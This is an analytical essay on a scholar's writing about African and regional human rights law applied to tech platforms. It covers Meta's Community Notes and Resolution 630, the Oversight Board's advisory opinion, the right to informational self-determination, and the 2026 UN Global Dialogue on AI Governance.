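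### Community Notes and Resolution 630

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. The algorithm, which Meta took from X, publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree rate it helpful, and it identifies those people from their past ratings alone. Unlike a fact-checker's "false" rating, a note does not reduce how many people see the post.

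The African Commission responded on 11 March 2025 with Resolution 630, whose full title begins *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies*. The Commission said that community notes were no substitute for independent fact-checking and that forces hostile to human rights could capture them. It wanted moderation to cover African languages fully, with enough human reviewers and properly trained AI. It also asked companies to assess the effect on human rights before changing their systems, especially around elections, health crises and possible conflict.

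Ayalew welcomed the resolution and compared replacing fact-checkers with notes to putting a bandage on a bullet wound. He expects people in conflict zones to struggle to agree on a note, and thinks organised groups could use multiple accounts to manipulate the ratings. His objection is hard to reconcile with his wish for a more communal form of moderation, since a crowd of users decides under the notes system. He could reply that the people who sign up to rate notes aren't the community, but he would then need to explain who belongs to it.

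Meta had so far ended fact-checking only in the United States, but Ayalew wrote as though it was ending in Africa as well. The risk to African fact-checkers was real, but Meta reportedly renewed its contracts outside the United States for 2026, with less money.

He also wanted the Commission to investigate platforms under Article 45 of the Charter, which sets out the Commission's mandate. He argues that companies neglect their responsibilities, citing Meta's handling of a recommendation to assess how people had used its services to spread hate speech in Ethiopia. He says Meta should have finished by July 2022 but had still not published the full assessment in June 2023.

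The Charter binds states, not companies. Article 45 lets the African Commission study human rights problems and make recommendations to governments. It could study Meta's record in Ethiopia and publish its findings, but it could not fine Meta or compel it to hand over documents. Ayalew's comparison with the European Commission is imperfect because that body enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, which binds companies.

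A more promising route would be to hold states responsible for failing to protect people from companies. The African Commission did this in the Nigerian oil pollution case, in which it recognised rights to housing and food. The binding instrument Ayalew earlier called for would also fill the gap, if African states agreed to it.

### The Oversight Board's opinion

Meta asked its Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded Community Notes. The Board responded in March 2026 with *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, in which it neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. Meta had not asked the Board to compare notes with fact-checking. The Board doubted that notes alone could do much about harmful misinformation. It cited a study that found only 8.3% of proposed notes on X were published, after an average delay of 26 hours.

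The Board advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, a history of large disinformation networks, a crisis or long conflict, or persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta to wait where it could not handle a country's languages. The system then worked in six languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Several of these are official languages in Africa, but none originated there.

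Ethiopia would surely qualify for exclusion, given its repeated internet shutdowns, its many languages and the war that began in September 2026. Exclusion would protect Ethiopians from manipulated notes but would not guarantee them fact-checkers.

The Board cited a submission by Ayalew and Maria O'Sullivan, an Australian legal scholar, among those arguing that repression and conflict affect whether notes can work safely. In *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, published later in Just Security, the two agree with the opinion's cautions and add that notes put a heavy burden on ordinary users, who must give their time and may face retaliation. In a shorter piece, *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, they point to the 2024 riots in Britain after the killing of three children in Southport. The think tank Demos found that notes on X did little to counter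 the false claims behind the riots, partly because most users never saw the notes.

Ayalew and O'Sullivan are too generous about how the Board consulted people. In Just Security, they count its 23 public comments by region. The United States and Canada sent eight, Europe five, Asia Pacific and Oceania another five, Latin America and the Caribbean three, and the Middle East and North Africa two. They call this diverse, yet none came from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board did include Africans among about 30 participants in its roundtables, and a count by location would miss an Ethiopian scholar writing from Jerusalem. Still, Ayalew criticised this kind of omission in Meta's human rights policy.

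The analysis also relies almost entirely on the ICCPR and the UN Guiding Principles. Ayalew and O'Sullivan quote Resolution 630 on the danger of capture, but they don't use the Charter's provisions on peoples' rights or duties. They may have chosen the law that the Board applies. Even so, they address most of Ayalew's usual concerns, including language, conflict and harm to minorities, without using the African approach.

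### Meta's response and the African guidelines

The Board's opinion does not bind Meta. Meta agreed in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026), updated on 5 June, to implement "in part" the recommendation on how to weigh the risks in each country. The Board had asked to see the company's criteria every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how Meta applied them. Meta said it planned to update the Board and discuss the form of the reports, but it did not commit to the six-month schedule or name any country it would leave out.

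The African Commission's guidelines are further along. Under Resolution 630, they are meant to help states monitor how well platforms protect the integrity of information. This could give governments useful leverage over companies, but some of those governments have restricted speech in the name of fighting falsehoods. Topsy-Sonoo, who is responsible for the guidelines, wrote to Gabon in February 2026 after it reportedly blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to stop false information.

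Media Monitoring Africa, a South African organisation now called Moxii Africa, launched consultations with UNESCO in 2025, according to CIPESA's *Consultations Launched for African Guidelines on Ensuring Information Integrity on Tech Platforms* (2025). Namumba reports in *Information Integrity as Africa Shapes Digital Platforms Governance* that the organisation has since held about 30 meetings across the continent with journalists, regulators, technology companies and others. The Commission reviewed a draft in July 2026 and is accepting public comments until 21 December.

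## Regional rights systems, new digital rights and AI governance

Ayalew's case for applying African law to platforms is part of a broader argument about regional human rights systems in his postdoctoral research. The three main systems are the African, European and Inter-American, each with its own treaties and court. *Thinking globally, acting regionally*, his two-part series on a Hebrew University blog, concentrates on the African and Inter-American systems, which he argues digital rights scholars mostly overlook.

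He gives three reasons why regional systems matter. The first is that culture shapes how people understand and apply rights. Here he relies on the American Anthropological Association, which argued during the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that no culture's standards should bind all of humanity. The second is that regional bodies can enforce rights with a better understanding of local conditions. The third is that classical international law mainly served Western interests, and weaker states have used regional law to resist it. He cites Judge Ammoun of the International Court of Justice, who wrote in 1970 that some Latin American norms were meant to protect countries there from more powerful industrialised states.

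To support the point about enforcement, Ayalew only has to show that regional courts and commissions do useful work. The point about culture needs different evidence, showing that their rules differ in content from the United Nations' and that the difference reflects something about the region.

### African examples

The two African cases he discusses are good evidence on enforcement. In 2022 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, held that Nigeria violated freedom of expression when it banned Twitter after Twitter removed a post by President Buhari. The court also held that access to Twitter complements that freedom. In *Ajavon v Benin* (2020), the African Court applied the four-step test to a law on online speech. It upheld the law because preventing racist and xenophobic insults was a legitimate aim and the restrictions were proportionate.

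But a court applying the ICCPR could have reasoned in much the same way. In an earlier Afronomicslaw post, *The Emerging role of African Sub-Regional Courts in Protecting Human Rights*, Ayalew and Christopher Yaw Nyinevi noted that the African Commission's 2019 Declaration follows "normative equivalency", the principle that people have the same rights online as offline. UN bodies also follow this principle.

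Ayalew's case for African leadership is stronger where a treaty creates a new right. Article 14(5) of the Malabo Convention gives people a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. For example, a bank could not let software alone decide to refuse someone a loan. Ayalew contrasts this with the UN, which he says has yet to develop new digital rights concerning AI. However, he concedes that the Convention's drafters relied too heavily on a 1995 European directive, which already had a similar rule.

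The African Digital Compact, which the African Union adopted in July 2024, is better evidence of regional priorities. Its first commitment is to affordable and reliable internet access, especially in rural and underserved areas. It also calls on states to pass comprehensive laws on digital rights and data protection. The UN adopted its own Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

Ayalew also values the African Commission's non-binding texts, such as its 2024 resolution on internet shutdowns during elections. He says they give governments model rules to copy, which seems right. He also calls them a source of *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the law requires a practice, which is one of the two requirements for customary international law. This goes too far, because the Commission does not speak for states. He faced the same difficulty in reading privacy into the Charter.

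### The Inter-American system and the right to be forgotten

In the second part of the series, Ayalew finds a communal conception of rights in the Americas as well. The Inter-American Court has held since 1985 that freedom of expression includes both an individual's right to speak and society's right to receive information. The American Declaration of 1948, like the African Charter, also lists duties to society. He proposes regional approaches to digital rights that build on this shared conception, because "one size does not fit all".

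Ayalew's best example of local history shaping a right is the right to be forgotten. In 2017 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights warned that removing online material or hiding it from search results could seriously interfere with free expression. It said that after decades of conflict and authoritarian rule, people in the Americas "want to remember and not to forget". The commission allowed for exceptions under data protection law. Ayalew considers this position appropriate given the region's past.

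Yet in the first part he presents the Malabo Convention's version of the right as a possible cause for celebration, since it made Africa the first region after Europe to recognise one. Many African countries, including Ethiopia, have also lived through war and dictatorship. If a former security chief asked a search engine to drop old reports of torture in his prisons, the Inter-American Commission's reasoning would count heavily against him, but under the Malabo Convention he could at least argue that the information was out of date. Ayalew does not explain why Ethiopians would have less need to remember than Argentinians. The regions may differ simply because the African drafters copied Europe.

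### The risk of fragmentation

Critics could object that such differences will fragment or weaken universal standards. A company would have to apply conflicting rules to the same search result, and a government could cite regional values to justify less protection than UN treaties require. The claw-back clause in the African Charter's article on free expression shows that regional texts can be weaker than universal ones.

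Ayalew does not answer this objection directly. His closest reply is that uniformity is impossible, so universal rules "should coexist alongside regional ones", with regional bodies acting as local agents of a global project. He points out that the founding documents of all three systems commit them to putting the Universal Declaration into practice. This is a reasonable answer when a regional court applies a shared rule to local facts or adds protection, but it doesn't help when the standards conflict.

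He could treat universal standards as a minimum that regions may exceed but not undercut. That would address governments that want to offer less protection, but it would not settle conflicts between free expression and privacy, where protecting one right more often means protecting the other less. He would also have to decide how far regional systems may depart from international human rights law, since he sometimes calls regional approaches a complement to it and sometimes an alternative.

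### A right to informational self-determination

The right to informational self-determination began in one country and spread between regions. In *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, on EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew and Yuval Shany define it as a person's ability to determine, in principle, when, how and to what extent others may collect, use or disclose their personal data. In a report on digital surveillance published on 9 October 2025, the Inter-American Commission called on the region's states to give effect to the right.

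The Inter-American Court had recognised it two years earlier in a case brought by CAJAR, a Colombian lawyers' collective. The case involved allegations that Colombian intelligence had spied on the group's members and shared some of the information with illegal armed groups. The court held that people whose data are in public files have five entitlements:

- to know what data the authorities hold, where the data came from, and why and for how long the authorities keep and share them;
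- to have inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data corrected;
- to have data erased if the authorities collected them unlawfully or no longer have a good reason to keep them, as long as erasure does not infringe other rights;
- to object to processing that causes harm or breaks the rules;
- to receive their data in a machine-readable format and have them transferred elsewhere.

The first entitlement shows what the right could add to privacy. A lawyer who suspects that an intelligence agency is watching her may be unable to prove that it has interfered with her private life, because the proof is in the agency's files. Under the new right, she can start by asking what the files contain. The court drew the right partly from the American Convention's guarantees of access to information and judicial protection, so she should also be able to challenge a refusal.

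The list would add less to data protection law, which already includes similar entitlements in many countries. Ayalew and Shany trace the idea to a 1983 ruling by Germany's constitutional court on a census law, and say it has become central to European data protection. The main gain is probably in legal status, because a parliament can exempt its intelligence services from a data protection statute, or repeal the statute, more easily than it can remove a right under the American Convention.

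Ayalew and Shany think the development matters because it gives people a means to resist unlawful surveillance, and because it recognises that surveillance threatens dignity and autonomy as well as privacy. They also read the judgment as an implicit admission that existing rights are inadequate for the digital age. This last point is the most contentious, since UN bodies have preferred to apply existing rights online. They do so partly because they worry about "rights inflation", in which a growing list of rights weakens the existing ones, and partly because states would struggle to agree on new rights.

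The authors reply that the court built the new right out of old ones, so the process is "evolutionary, not revolutionary". They compare it with the right not to be subject to enforced disappearance, which also grew out of more general rights. This answers the worry about rights inflation well, but it weakens their claim that existing rights were inadequate. If a court could find all five entitlements in articles from 1969, those articles may only have needed interpreting. A separate right could still be useful in practice, since it gives victims a definite list of demands.

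The right spread from Germany to European law and then to Latin America, which is also relevant to fragmentation. A region can try out a new right before the rest of the world accepts it, and Ayalew and Shany urge other human rights bodies to follow. But this right has European roots and gives individuals control on the basis of personal autonomy, so it fits poorly with Ayalew's argument that the Inter-American system offers a communal alternative.

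The authors mention AI only near the end. They cite a separate opinion by Judge Rodrigo Mudrovitsch, who feared that AI would give surveillance authorities more power, for example through facial recognition and genetic databases. They call for other "new digital and AI human rights" but do not say what these should be.

### The first UN dialogue on AI governance

Ayalew deals with AI more directly in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), which he wrote with José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns and published on EJIL: Talk!. It discusses the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, which the UN held for the first time in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations.

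The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Governments discuss AI there with companies, researchers and civil society under four headings: opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights. The same resolution set up a panel of 40 independent experts, who present a scientific assessment at each session. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules. Its main product is a summary by the two co-chairs. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, the summary carries less political weight because states do not negotiate it.

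Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns see the Dialogue as a place to compare and contest the approaches of smaller forums such as the G7 and the OECD, and to make them compatible where appropriate. They argue that this requires states to have at least a shared idea of the problem. They looked for one in delegations' statements and found that human rights did not provide it. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The authors conclude that governments are divided over the need for a human rights-based approach to AI.

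The bloc's statement supports their account of the wording but makes the conclusion less certain. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", but it also described safeguards against discrimination, human oversight and respect for international law as essential. Uruguay delivered the statement and evidently saw no contradiction between speaking for a bloc that left out human rights and endorsing them in its own name. A joint statement contains what a large membership can agree to emphasise, so an omission is weak evidence of what each member thinks.

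The co-chairs were also more optimistic, naming respect for human rights, especially the protection of children, as one of four areas of emerging convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. States did not have to negotiate that summary, so they may well accept the phrase and still disagree about what it requires. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions called the discussion of human rights uneven and asked governments to treat AI governance as a human rights issue rather than only a development one.

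### Access to AI as common ground

Ayalew and his co-authors think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments. They pair it with the capacity to govern AI, so that countries can set conditions on the technology they receive. Universal access suits the UN's development work and, unlike human rights, came up repeatedly. The Group of 77 asked for practical help, including technology transfer, stronger regulators and universities, and money. But the financing it proposed is voluntary, so any commitments would depend on governments and companies choosing to pay.

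In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is inherently desirable. They think this assumption obscures who profits from AI's spread and whether it works in development projects at all. They also note that the Dialogue largely left out domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war. The UN has no power to enforce what participants discuss, they add, and the United States stayed outside the process or at its edges. They want mandatory disclosures from AI companies and red lines that governments can enforce.

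The emphasis on governance capacity addresses part of this criticism. A health ministry that can test a diagnostic system on its own patients is in a much better position than one that only receives a free licence. But greater capacity doesn't address the concern about surveillance, because it also lets a government watch its citizens more effectively. In a country like Ethiopia, which has a record of internet shutdowns, access to AI without protection for rights could make things worse.

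AI governance can start from both development and human rights. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) describes African countries as taking a development approach while also hoping to protect human rights through data governance. The African Charter makes development a right of peoples, so African states could demand access to AI as a matter of rights. The African Commission's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), begun under a 2021 resolution, covers this right alongside individual ones such as free expression and work. In the study, the Commission warns that African states could become vulnerable to outside influence if they depend too much on imported AI.

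Regional cooperation might reduce that dependence. In *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), published on The Global, Emrys Schoemaker argues that competing models led by the United States, China and the UN leave little choice to states with limited capacity, and he recommends that these states cooperate regionally. His recommendation is close to Ayalew's reasoning about human rights systems, but Schoemaker counts the UN among the sources of pressure, whereas Ayalew and his co-authors see the UN's Dialogue as a possible meeting point.

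In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), Joris de Mooij is fairly hopeful about the UN's role. He thinks the Dialogue's universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard for states to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. He expects the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, to seek common understandings on priority areas.
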